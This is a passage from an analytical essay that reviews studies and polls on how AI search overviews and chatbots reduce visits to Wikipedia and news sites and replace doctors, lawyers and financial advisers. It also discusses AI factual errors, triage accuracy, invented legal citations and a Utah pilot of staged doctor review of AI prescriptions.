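For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google and Chrome to run a browser extension for two weeks in January and February 2026. For 374 of them, the extension removed every AI overview before it appeared and moved the other results up. Another 396 saw Google as usual. Over 95% of these two groups noticed no change or weren't sure, so they are unlikely to have changed their behaviour to suit the researchers.

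Google produced an overview for about 42% of searches. When it did, people who saw the overview made 0.38 visits to outside websites per search, compared with 0.61 for people whose overviews the extension had hidden. The overviews cut visits by 38% and raised the share of zero-click searches from 54% to 72%, an increase of a third. In a June 2026 revision, Agarwal and Sen put the two effects slightly higher, at 39.8% and 34.5%.

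On searches that triggered no overview, the two groups behaved alike, as expected if the overviews caused the difference. People who saw overviews didn't search more often, so they weren't making up the lost visits through extra Google searches.

These figures also give a diversion ratio of 0.18, meaning that 18 of every 100 searches with an overview lead to no visit but would have led to at least one without it. In another 54, people wouldn't have opened a page anyway, perhaps because the short extracts under the links gave them enough information. The remaining 28 still lead to a visit.

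Almost all of the loss came from overviews at the top of the page, where Google puts more than 80% of them. Overviews lower down made no measurable difference, although Google may place them there for different kinds of questions. The first ordinary result lost the most visits, which is bad for a site like Wikipedia that tends to rank near the top.

In a survey afterwards, people without overviews said they were just as satisfied with their searches and found information just as easily. This is a little surprising, since many people evidently read the overview and stopped there. The survey could easily have missed a few seconds saved per search, and people who hadn't noticed that the overviews were gone had no reason to compare, but a large benefit from overviews would probably have shown up in the responses.

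The other 295 participants got AI Mode, Google's conversational search, in place of the usual results. Many of them removed the extension or found a way round it, so this part of the experiment is only suggestive. Those who stayed visited far fewer outside websites.

An earlier observational study, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), found a similar gap in the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. Participants clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with an overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the overview about 1% of the time. Differences between the questions probably explain little of this gap. Overviews would look more harmful than they are if Google showed them mainly for questions that never led to many clicks. But in the experiment, questions that triggered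 an overview led to almost as many visits as the others once the extension had hidden it (0.61 per search, compared with 0.66).

### The same articles in three languages

In *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026) matched about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with their German versions, and slightly more with their French versions, and used difference-in-differences to compare the visits they received from search engines. They chose this comparison because Google's AI overviews reached the editions' readers at different times. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, where overviews became standard in May 2024. Most readers of the German and French editions live in Europe, where Google didn't make them standard until 2025.

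In the German comparison, search engines sent the average English article 4,222 visits per month before May 2024 and 3,559 per month over the rest of the year, a fall of 15.7%. The overviews can't explain all of that fall, because visits to the German versions of the same articles also fell, from 624 to 557 (10.8%), in a country with no overviews. English articles kept 84.3% of their visits and German ones kept 89.2%, a ratio of about 0.945, so the English articles lost 5.45% relative to the German ones. The French comparison gives a relative loss of 4.82%.

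These estimates come from a revision dated October 2026. An earlier version put the loss at about 15%, and several later papers still cite that figure.

Before May 2024, traffic to the English edition had followed roughly the same trend as traffic to the other two. When Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan reran the analysis as if overviews had arrived in March, they found no effect. The result would hold only if any divergence between the editions for other reasons was small. A comparison with Japanese articles gave a much larger fall of 16.5%, but it covers only three months and a very different readership, so they treat it as evidence of the effect's direction and not its size.

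A 5% loss comes to about 100 million visits a month. The true loss is probably larger, because people who arrive from a search engine often go on to read other Wikipedia articles, and the estimate leaves those later visits out.

### Why one study finds 38% and the other 5%

Agarwal and Sen's 38% is the loss on searches where an overview appears, while Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan's 5% is an average over all search visits to English Wikipedia. Many of those visits came from searches without an overview or from countries that didn't have overviews yet.

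The experiment and the Wikipedia estimate can be made roughly comparable. Across all searches in the experiment, with and without an overview, visits fell by about 16%. If only the 40% of Wikipedia's traffic that comes from the United States had been exposed to overviews, Wikipedia would have lost about 6% of its visits. But overviews were rarer in 2024 than in 2026. If they appeared on 18% of searches, as Chapekis and colleagues found in March 2025, the same calculation gives a loss of about 3%. The Wikipedia estimate falls between 3% and 6%.

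This is only a rough check, because Google launched overviews in Britain, India and four other countries in August 2024, and the questions that Wikipedia answers well are probably more likely than most to trigger one. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan suggest other reasons for the difference, including that volunteers for a browser experiment may be unusually active and knowledgeable users. But the studies don't really conflict, and the 5% figure is probably too low today, since overviews now appear on more searches in more countries.

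### People who start using a chatbot

Some people ask a chatbot instead of searching Google. In *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior*, Padilla, Lam and colleagues (2025) studied the desktop browsing records of 2,041 Americans who started using ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, mostly during 2023. They compared people who had already started with people who would start later, which is fairer than comparing them with people who never did.

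Little changed at first, but from about 20 weeks after they started, the new users made 22% fewer searches than they otherwise would have. Their use of the thousand most popular websites held steady, while their use of all other sites fell by about 44%. This last estimate is very imprecise, and the true fall could be anywhere from 6% to 82%. If small sites lose the most, the effect on checking could be worse than it appears from the overall numbers, because a page with few readers has few people who might spot a mistake.

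In September 2025, Padilla and colleagues reported no significant effect on visits to Wikipedia, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a large effect. Their best estimate is a fall of 8%, within a range from a fall of 88% to a rise of 72%.

The study is also out of date on news, because today's assistants search the web and summarise the day's events. Nearly all chatbots at the time of the study worked from fixed training data and couldn't look anything up, so they were useless for current events, and visits to news sites didn't change.

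### Wikipedia's readers and editors

In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, reported that human page views were about 8% lower than in the same months of 2024. According to Pew Research Center, the foundation attributes the fall to generative AI and AI search summaries. Search Engine Journal's *Wikipedia Traffic Down As AI Answers Rise* reports that the foundation also blames social platforms.

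Around May 2025, Wikipedia had unusually heavy traffic that looked human, but much of it came from bots designed to escape detection. The foundation improved its filters and reclassified the traffic from March to August, which produced the 8% figure. If similar bots inflated the 2024 figures and nobody removed them, the real fall was smaller. Comparing one year with the next also can't separate the effect of AI from other changes. For example, German Wikipedia's visits from search fell by more than 8% in 2024, without any AI overviews.

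Henner (2026), a former chair of the foundation's board, calculates that page views have fallen by 9% since 2016, while the internet has grown by 83%. If his count is comparable with the foundation's, most of the fall in page views is recent, but Wikipedia's share of people's attention had probably been shrinking for years before that.

Any reader can correct a Wikipedia page, so errors can last longer when fewer people visit. Suppose, with a made-up rate, that one in 1,000 visitors who see a false sentence fixes it. The median English article in the German comparison got 628 visits a month from search engines, so the error would last about 48 days on average. It would last 51 days with 5% fewer visits and 78 days with 38% fewer. These increases would be smaller if most of the lost visitors only wanted a date or a name and would never have fixed anything.

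It is harder to say whether AI has reduced editing. *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues, 2026) covers English Wikipedia from 2001 to July 2025. Editing peaked around 2007, 15 years before ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT can't have started the decline. The number of people who edit articles in a given month has fallen by 69% since the peak, and in most parts of the site the busiest 1% of editors do a growing share of the work.

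Reeves and colleagues found that when ChatGPT appeared, edits to Wikipedia's policy pages immediately fell by 22% relative to article edits, and edits to discussions about those policies fell by 25%. Edits to article talk pages, where people raise and debate problems with an article, rose by about 11% on the same measure, although fewer people were making them. None of these differences kept growing afterwards.

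That is only mildly reassuring, because the study uses article edits as its baseline. If ChatGPT had reduced article edits and discussion by the same proportion, the method would not have detected the decline. Editors have also had more to do. After long and sometimes heated arguments, they decided in March 2026 to bar AI-generated content from English Wikipedia.

*Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025) examines edits to articles up to six months old. If people were asking ChatGPT instead of using Wikipedia, views and edits should have fallen most for the articles most similar to ChatGPT's answers. They barely changed for those articles and rose for the less similar ones. They might have risen for the first group too without ChatGPT, but a lack of growth is weaker evidence of harm than a decline would be.

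### Why Reddit gained

Reddit, a discussion site made up of separate communities, seems to have benefited from the overviews. Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026), in *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*, used a Google rule that keeps sexually explicit communities out of overviews but not out of ordinary search results. They compared the explicit communities with all the others, 105,012 in total, before and after overviews reached six more countries in August 2024. In the communities that overviews could cite, daily comments rose by 12.0% and the number of commenters by 12.4%, relative to the explicit ones.

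Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the type of content. An overview can fully answer a question about the capital of France but not one about what it's like to live in Paris, so for the second question it works more as an advertisement for the discussion than a substitute for it. Comments rose 2.3 times as much in communities devoted to opinions and experiences as in those devoted to facts. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan offer a second explanation. Reddit often ranks low in ordinary results but is one of the sources that overviews cite most, so the overviews made it more visible. Wikipedia was already near the top of the page and had less visibility to gain.

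The benefit may not last. After Google introduced AI Mode, which lets people ask follow-up questions, the communities devoted to experiences lost their advantage in comments and more than half their advantage in commenters.

The 12% may also partly reflect a trend that began before the overviews. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) compares 26 communities where people ask for information with 90 hobby communities, before and after ChatGPT's launch. It then repeats the comparison at 66 earlier dates, before ChatGPT existed. The two groups were already diverging at rates similar to the published estimates of ChatGPT's effect. Communities for idle curiosity lost 18% of their posts after the launch, continuing an existing trend. Explicit communities could have been diverging from the rest of Reddit in the same way, in which case Zhang and colleagues attributed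 some of that divergence to the overviews.

If the gain is real, it is good for error-correction, because comments are public and strangers can dispute them. But Zhang and colleagues found no clear change in the number of new posts, so overviews may bring people into existing discussions without starting many new ones.

### News from chatbots

Chatbots are still a minor source of news. The share of people who use one for news each week rose from 7% in 2025 to 10% in 2026, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of its annual Digital News Report. Only 1% call a chatbot their main source. Most of the growth came from parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America and from southern and eastern Europe. Amy Ross Arguedas, one of the report's authors, says in the Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026) that use is stagnant in the United States and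 that the British figure, 4%, is the lowest of any country in the survey.

The people who use chatbots for news are mostly those who already follow it closely. Among those who follow the news most intensively, 18% use a chatbot for it each week, compared with 7% of those who check the news once a day. These readers may also send in the most corrections, but so far they mostly seem to be using chatbots in addition to newspapers. A third of users ask a chatbot how reliable a news source is.

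Only 20% of people trust news from chatbots, while 37% trust most news most of the time. GIJN's *'Unsettled Time'* reports that 32% trust news they find through search engines and 22% trust news on social media. The figure for chatbots is low mainly because only 17% of people who don't use them trust their news, compared with 44% of users. Trust may grow as more people use chatbots, or people who distrust them may keep avoiding them.

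The survey also asked how often people click through to the original report. Across 27 countries, 4% of all respondents say they always or often do so from a chatbot, compared with 19% from search and 17% from social media. Most of these respondents don't use chatbots for news. Among those who do, GIJN gives the share as 42%. The two figures are consistent, because about 9% of people in those countries use chatbots for news, and 42% of 9% is roughly 4%. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* gives the 4% straight after a figure for active users, which makes it look as if nearly all of them ignore the original reports.

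The 42% is probably too high as a measure of behaviour, because people don't remember their clicks well and checking the source sounds like the responsible answer. Chapekis and colleagues recorded what people did on Google and found that users clicked on a cited source in only 1% of visits to pages with an overview. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since few Google searches are about news, but the difference is very large. People who click through from a chatbot are more likely than search or social media users to say they want to verify the news or find out about its source.

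For some searches about breaking news, Google lists newspapers' own reports instead of showing an AI overview. It does show overviews for background questions about the same events, so newspapers are losing people who look up background, such as how a war started, sooner than people who look up that morning's news.

### What readers get instead of the page

A lost visit matters less if Google's AI overview is as good as the page it replaces. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches on Google in March and April 2026. Google showed an overview for 13.7% of all the searches and 64.7% of those phrased as questions.

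The overviews cited fairly credible sources. Xu and colleagues gave each website a numerical credibility score, and the sites cited in overviews scored higher than those on the first page of ordinary results. An earlier study had found the opposite, but it used broad categories that can group a careful newspaper with a partisan one. Nearly 30% of the cited sites didn't appear on the first page of results, so a reader who trusts the overview's sources is relying on Google to select them in a way she can't see.

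The overviews were less good at reporting what the sources said. Xu and colleagues split them into 98,020 claims, compared each with the pages it cited, and found no support for 11.0%. The cited pages contradicted 4.1% of the claims, and the other 7.0% or so didn't appear in the text that the researchers could retrieve. Some of those may well be true. A claim that matches its source can also be false, as it would be if an overview repeated the health website's mistake about the antacid. The 11% is therefore the share of claims that lack the backing their citations imply, not the share that are false.

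Google's overviews misreported credible sources about as often as bad ones, so the company could choose better sources and still have much the same share of unsupported claims.

These mistakes are also hard for readers to catch. Suppose 1,000 people read an overview with a claim that its source contradicts. If 1% open a cited page, only ten people could notice the contradiction, and some of them will open the wrong page. Someone who had gone straight to the source would have read the correct version. A reader who notices the mistake can't edit the overview as she could a Wikipedia article, and other readers won't see any complaint she sends to Google. Google can correct an overview for every future reader at once, but that doesn't help the people who have already read it.

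### Google, publishers and regulators

Google says that overviews make searching easier, that their links send people to useful pages, and that the remaining visits are of higher quality. Agarwal and Sen found no difference between people with and without overviews in how long they stayed on the pages they opened or how quickly they left. Google's claim that overviews generally don't make things up as other AI systems do is harder to assess. Xu and colleagues cite audits of other AI systems in which at least half of the statements lacked full support, so 11% for overviews may be good by comparison.

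Publishers have reported heavy losses of traffic. Xu and colleagues cite a survey in which the typical large publisher's visits from Google fell by 10% over eight weeks in mid-2025, compared with a year earlier. They also mention a travel blog, The Planet D, that closed after losing 90% of its traffic. These reports don't isolate the effect of overviews, and the sites that suffered most are the most likely to make the news. At least half of the pages that overviews cite carry advertising, so a lost visit often means lost income. Google's own advertising seems unaffected, since people in the experiment clicked on sponsored links just as often when overviews appeared.

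Zhang and colleagues list some of the responses. The education company Chegg and the publisher Penske Media have sued Google over its summaries, American senators have called for antitrust investigations, and the European Parliament wants AI companies to pay for the publishers' content they use. The European Commission and Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, are also looking at AI Overviews.

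Britain has focused on giving publishers control over whether overviews use their content. Stronach's *Study*, an article for the trade publication MediaCat UK, reports that Google will test the controls in Britain before offering them worldwide. Tim Cowen, a competition lawyer who co-founded the Movement for an Open Web, called the British rules only a first step. He objected that they don't give publishers a way to earn money or explain how anyone would enforce them against Google.

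Agarwal and Sen point out that an opt-out may not bring many readers back. If one newspaper withdraws, Google can still write the overview from other publishers' pages, and the newspaper won't regain most of its lost visits. Withdrawing might also eventually hurt its place in the ordinary results. But staying in brings few visitors too, since links inside overviews produced only about 8% of clicks in the experiment. If all the good publishers withdrew together, the overviews would probably get worse, and readers might return to the publishers or accept the worse answers.

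Agarwal and Sen would rather see Google make its links more prominent and try designs that give readers a real way to reach the original page. That fits their finding that overviews do the most damage when they appear at the top of the page, though nobody has shown that a bigger link would get many more people to click. They also consider licence fees, which could replace some of the lost advertising income but would probably favour large publishers because they have more bargaining power. Fees could keep some reporters and editors in their jobs, which the history of Craigslist suggests is important, but they wouldn't replace the readers who used to write in when a story was wrong.

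## Are people consulting AI instead of doctors, lawyers and financial advisers?

It is harder to measure how often AI replaces professional advice than how often it replaces website visits, which browser extensions can record. Nobody keeps a record when someone asks ChatGPT about a rash and decides not to see a doctor, so researchers mostly have to ask people what they did. In American polls, most people who consult AI about their health still see doctors, but about one in seven recent users said they had skipped a visit because of the AI's answer. In law, far more people now sue without a lawyer, though there is little sign so far that lawyers are losing clients to AI.

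### What the polls asked

In late 2025, one in four adults surveyed by Gallup had used AI for health information or advice, according to *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) by West Health, a non-profit organisation that works on health costs. A few months later, KFF (2026), a health research organisation, found that 32% had done so in the past year. By June the share was 34%, according to the Pew Research Center report *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026).

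Some of that increase probably comes from the wording. A question that KFF (2026) has asked more than once gives better evidence of growth. The share of adults who used AI for health information at least monthly rose from 17% in June 2024 to 29% in May 2026.

| Poll | Dates | Adults | What people said they had done | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Health | 27 October to 22 December 2025 | 5,660 | Used AI for health information or advice at any time | 25% |
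| KFF | 24 February to 2 March 2026 | 1,343 | Used AI for physical or mental health information in the past year | 32% |
| KFF | 7 to 31 May 2026 | 2,480 | Use AI for health information at least monthly | 29% |
| Kikuchi and colleagues | 22 to 28 June 2026 | 3,488 | Ever use a chatbot for at least one of eight health reasons | 34% |

The Pew survey comes closest to addressing whether people use AI instead of seeing a doctor. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) lists one of the eight reasons as "to help decide whether to go to a doctor or other healthcare provider". Among chatbot users, 29% chose it, which is 15% of all adults. In KFF's March poll, 16% of adults had used AI for much the same reason. Neither figure shows how many of these people then went to a provider, and the results that Pew has released don't cover skipped visits.

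Kikuchi and colleagues found that people with high incomes and college degrees were more likely than others to use chatbots for health. That is some evidence against the view that assistants mostly serve people who had no adviser, although KFF's May poll found monthly use at about three in ten in every income and education group. But in KFF's March poll, 30% of uninsured adults had asked AI about mental health, compared with 14% of insured adults.

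### Skipping a visit and not following up

In the March poll, 42% of people who had asked AI about their physical health didn't follow up with a doctor or other provider (KFF press release, *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information*, 2026). Of those who had asked about mental health, 58% didn't see a mental health professional, though this figure comes from only 234 people and has a margin of error of plus or minus 8 percentage points. These percentages don't necessarily represent lost visits.

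People counted as not following up with a doctor after asking AI haven't necessarily skipped a visit because of it. A woman who asks why her knee aches after a run might never have gone to a doctor about it. A man who asks what his test results mean may have seen his doctor the day before. Someone else may have wanted an appointment and failed to get one. The count can also miss visits that AI did replace, since a person who saw a doctor once after asking AI might otherwise have gone three times.

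Gallup found that 14% of people who had used AI for health in the past 30 days said its information or advice had led them not to see a provider they would otherwise have seen. West Health reports that 84% still saw one, which seems very high for a single month. The two shares add up to 98%, so they are probably answers to the same question, and the 84% probably includes people who would not have seen a provider anyway.

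Both West Health and *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, Raynes and Maese's account of the survey for Gallup, convert the 14% to about 14 million Americans. The published figures don't support that. If a quarter of adults is 66 million people, 14% of that group is about 9 million. The correct figure would be lower still, because the 14% applies only to the smaller number who had used AI for health in the past month.

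The diversion ratio is probably well below 14%, because that figure is a share of users and the ratio is measured per use. If 100 users average five questions a month and 14 of them skip one visit each, the ratio is 14 in 500, or about 3%. Even 14% is far below the 60% break-even share in the earlier made-up example.

Doctors could still lose a noticeable amount of work. Suppose 15% of adults are recent users, and the average adult normally sees a doctor once every four months. If 14% of those users each skip one visit a month, doctors lose about 8% of their visits. A fall that large should show up in clinics' appointment records, which could be used to check what people tell Gallup.

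People who see a doctor because an assistant told them to may offset some of these losses, but the published results don't show how many there are. In the closest figures, 22% of users said AI had helped them identify a problem earlier, and 46% said it had made them more confident when talking to a provider. Nineteen percent said it had helped them avoid unnecessary tests or procedures, though patients can't always tell which tests were unnecessary.

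The Star's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026) concludes from the polls that AI hasn't stopped people from seeking professional care, since about eight in ten adults had consulted a professional for health information in the past year. That figure suggests most people haven't given up doctors altogether, but it wouldn't show if they were going less often, such as twice a year instead of four times.

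In KFF's March poll, 21% of people under 30 had asked AI about their physical health and then not followed up with a provider, about twice the share among older adults. But 38% of users under 30 said a major reason for asking AI was having no regular provider or being unable to get an appointment, so for many of them AI may not have replaced a visit.

### Appointments at a Chinese hospital

*Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that recorded what patients did instead of relying on their memories. It covered more than 10,000 outpatient visits over a month at a large public hospital in China. The researchers randomly chose some doctors, then gave a random half of those doctors' patients access to a chatbot before the appointment. Only 17% of the patients with access used it.

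Access made no material difference to whether patients turned up. That is some evidence against substitution, but all of these patients had already booked, so the experiment can't show how many people would never have booked if they had asked a chatbot first.

The chatbot did affect what happened at the appointment. The share of visits that ended with a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and the share that included a diagnostic test rose by 2.7 points, from 23%. The chatbot's advice may explain both changes, because it added a warning 88% of the time when it mentioned antibiotics but recommended tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute this difference to developers' fear of liability, since a company is more likely to get into trouble over a harmful drug than an unnecessary test.

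If doctors at the hospital were prescribing too many antibiotics, the chatbot may have helped to correct a common error. But it pushed everyone in the same direction, so if its advice had been wrong, many patients would have brought the same mistake to their doctors, who would have been the independent check on it. The effect was concentrated among doctors who described themselves as open to patients' views, while those who stressed their own authority barely changed what they prescribed. Which attitude is better depends on whether the patient is right.

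Doctors found the patients with chatbot access easier to talk to and clearer about their symptoms, but less compliant. These patients were less satisfied and said they were less likely to follow the doctor's advice. Several of these survey estimates are imprecise. The doctors didn't start treating their other patients differently, during the experiment or afterwards. They don't seem to have learned anything from these patients that helped later ones, perhaps because so few patients used the chatbot.

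Patients with access were also slightly less likely to come back within two weeks. They may have been healthier, or they may have asked a chatbot instead.

### What the doctor would have caught

Skipping a visit does a patient little harm if the assistant was right that she didn't need it. The trial mentioned earlier, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), found that chatbots helped members of the public no more than a search engine did. It tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which are too old to show how often current assistants are right that a visit is unnecessary, but it does show where these conversations go wrong.

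Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios written by doctors and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it. When the models received the full text of a scenario, they named a relevant condition 95% of the time. When participants described the scenario in their own words, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 66% to 73% of conversations. Participants included one in their final answer less than 35% of the time. Information was lost both when people explained the problem and when they decided which of the model's suggestions to believe.

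The researchers read 30 conversations closely and found that the opening message left out something important in 16 of them. In another case, two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Newer models may handle both problems better, but a doctor can also see symptoms that a patient forgets to mention, such as being unable to turn her neck.

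The more alarming figure, that ChatGPT underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies, comes from *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* by Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026). They tested how well ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, judged how urgently patients needed care in 60 written cases, each in 16 versions. The 52% is 33 of 64 answers, all about just two conditions, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 mistakes.

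In another 128 answers about strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and tears in the aorta, ChatGPT Health never underestimated the emergency. Across all six conditions, it did so in 17% of answers. That is still far too high for emergencies, but the researchers chose the cases, so neither percentage measures how often real users get dangerous advice.

One case described a man who had thought about taking a lot of pills. ChatGPT Health showed a crisis-line banner in all 16 versions of the case, but in none once the researchers added normal test results, which have no bearing on whether he was in danger. It also recommended more care than necessary in 65% of cases that people could have managed at home, a mistake that sends people to doctors instead of keeping them away.

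Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the four main emergency cases to six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models underestimated the urgency 17% of the time in the original multiple-choice format and 50% of the time in free text. But in all the apparent free-text mistakes, the models recommended same-day care. The scoring counted this as "within 24–48 hours" because the answer didn't send the patient straight to an emergency department.

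Free-text answers also often told the patient to check something and go to hospital if the result was worse than expected. This advice is sensible if the patient does check, but a test that ends after one message can't give credit for it. So the 52% figure is weak evidence about today's assistants, though the replication didn't test ChatGPT Health.

Besides citing its figure of nearly 99% for GPT-5 models, OpenAI replied that real conversations run over several messages in which the model asks questions, as Axios reported. For OpenAI's later *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), doctors with unlimited time and internet access wrote answers to health questions, and other doctors compared these with the models' answers. The reviewers rated the answers from GPT-5.5 Instant, which was then available to free users, above those the doctors wrote, and found that the model missed fewer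 warning signs.

Assistants can also triage patients well if they follow the guidelines that nurses use. *ALLMTS* (Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that selects a telephone triage guideline and works through its questions in order. The system chose the right level of care in 98% of 50 scenarios, compared with 94% for a panel of five nurses. On a larger set it scored 95%, while a language model without the guidelines scored 47% and often sent people to more urgent care than they needed. But the system uses the same guidelines as the nurses, so it isn't an independent check on their advice. If a guideline is wrong, both will probably give the wrong advice.

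Patients may not act on a triage tool's advice, even in an emergency. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* covers a study in which 53% of patients whom a tool judged to be emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. Some may have gone elsewhere or recovered, but a doctor seeing them in person could have called an ambulance.

These tests cover the person's own health, not what doctors would have learned and passed on. OpenAI does some of that learning itself by monitoring billions of health messages a week for possible factual errors. The share of answers with at least one suspected error fell by 71% in two months. A pharmacist couldn't spot patterns on that scale. The monitoring helps future users, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention telling people who had already received a wrong answer, or alerting regulators to problems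 that start elsewhere, such as a false claim on a popular website.

Users notice some errors, but they may not often look for them. In Gallup's survey, 11% of recent users said AI had recommended something they believed was unsafe. In a small survey by Yun and Bickmore (2025), 12 of 63 people who had consulted a chatbot checked its answer against another source, a lower rate than for search engines or social media. People were also less likely to act on the chatbot's advice, which may be why fewer checked it.

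### Suing without a lawyer

American federal courts record whether each plaintiff has a lawyer, so the evidence on law doesn't depend on people's memories. For about two decades, people representing themselves brought around 11% of federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. Shah and Levy (2026) found in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* that the share reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* reports that such cases rose from an average of about 23,000 a year before ChatGPT to 41,490 in 2025.

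Shah and Levy also ran an AI detector on 1,600 complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit. It found AI-generated text in 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. The increase in cases was mainly in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where the main task is to write a clear account of what happened. There was almost no increase in patent and securities cases, which need more expertise.

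Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the data can't prove that AI is driving the increase. Shah and Levy agree that they haven't shown cause and effect, because everyone got access to the new models at once, leaving no comparison group. Still, the timing and the AI-written complaints make it likely that AI caused a good part of the rise.

Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, compared filings before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Cases filed without a lawyer rose by 2,271 a quarter, from 4,152 to 6,423, while cases filed with one fell by 1,017, from 31,654 to 30,637. If that whole drop came from people who represented themselves instead of hiring a lawyer, they would account for 45% of the increase.

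The true share is probably much lower. Civil rights cases rose both with and without lawyers, and in the other category with a large increase, cases with lawyers had begun to fall before ChatGPT. Cohen-Sasson found no clear evidence that AI was displacing lawyers. But lawsuits are only a small part of what lawyers do. Court records don't show how many people ask an assistant to explain a lease that they would once have paid a solicitor to read.

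A lawyer also checks a claim before it reaches a court, and often advises the client to drop it. When people file without a lawyer, the judge has to do that checking. Cohen-Sasson identified complaints probably drafted with AI from features of the writing, and 61% of them were dismissed, compared with 54% of similar complaints without those features. The suspected AI complaints cited more legal authorities but were no more likely to win. This doesn't show that AI made them worse, because people with weak cases may be more likely to use it, perhaps after a lawyer has turned them down.

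Judges are getting busier as a result, and only Congress can add permanent federal judgeships. According to Shah and Levy, by mid-2025 the number of motions, responses and orders in the first six months of these cases had risen to more than two and a half times the average before AI. ArentFox Schiff's *AI-Powered Pro Se Litigation Is Flooding Federal Courts* reports that judges have called the trend an "existential threat". That may be an exaggeration, but like the newspaper editor with too many letters, they have too much to read.

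### Invented cases

Courts have been good at catching one kind of AI error, the invented citation. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, a passenger's lawyers filed a brief citing several court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The airline's lawyers couldn't find the decisions. The judge fined the passenger's lawyers $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to the real judges whose names appeared on the invented opinions.

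All four steps of error correction worked here. The false claim reached someone able to check it, the other side's lawyers noticed the problem, the judge corrected it in a public decision, and the people it concerned received a letter. Lawyers elsewhere also learned from the case, though others have still made the same mistake.

The check worked because the airline's lawyers had a reason to look for mistakes and an independent source, a database of real decisions. It is weaker when neither side has a lawyer. When someone at home asks an assistant whether her landlord can keep her deposit, there is no opponent to look for mistakes. Nobody knows how many invented citations get through. AI-drafted complaints contain more citations, so each complaint takes longer to check, and judges have more complaints to read.

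### Financial advice

There is much less evidence on financial advice. Because so few people in Britain take financial advice, most of those who ask an assistant about a pension probably have no adviser to replace. The British regulator's 2024 survey is too early to show whether advisers have since lost clients to assistants.

A patient with the wrong diagnosis may get worse within days, but someone who takes too much risk with a pension may not find out for 20 years. In Britain, clients who think an adviser gave them unsuitable advice can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order compensation and publishes its decisions, so other advisers can learn from them. People who follow a general-purpose chatbot's advice usually can't use the ombudsman, so their mistakes don't add to this record, though that is a loss only if they would otherwise have had an adviser.

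### Utah's staged review

Utah is testing a way to keep doctors as a check on AI without paying them to see every patient. Gizmodo reported that AI tools can already renew prescriptions there. In October 2026 the state began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes the safeguards. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions for the next 400 after they are made, and then checks a weekly sample.

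A statistical argument supports relaxing the review in this way. If a doctor finds no mistakes in 100 prescriptions, she can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3%. After 500 without a mistake, the limit is about 0.6%. She learns less from each further prescription, so her time is probably better spent elsewhere.

A weekly sample is slower to catch a problem that appears later, for example after a software update. Suppose the system writes 200 prescriptions a week, one in 100 of them is wrong, and the doctor checks 20. She has an 18% chance of seeing a wrong one in any given week, so she takes between five and six weeks on average to find the first. By then about 11 patients have had the wrong cream. Checking all 200 would usually catch the problem in the first week, but she would have to do ten times as much checking.

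That delay seems acceptable for acne cream but much less so for a heart drug, where 11 mistakes could include a death. A state that extended the scheme to riskier medicines would need larger samples or a longer period of full approval.

The calculation also assumes that the doctor recognises a mistake when she sees one. As with double checks in hospitals, a doctor who has approved 100 prescriptions in a row may not look hard at the next. If she sees only the information that the AI collected, she can't catch a question it left out. One way to test this assumption would be to slip a few deliberately wrong prescriptions into her sample and count how many she notices.

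## Are libraries and expert question sites losing their questions?

Programmers have almost stopped asking one another questions on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site, and AI is probably the main reason. There is much less evidence on libraries. A few surveys and staff accounts describe how students and librarians deal with AI, but they don't show whether readers now ask librarians fewer questions.

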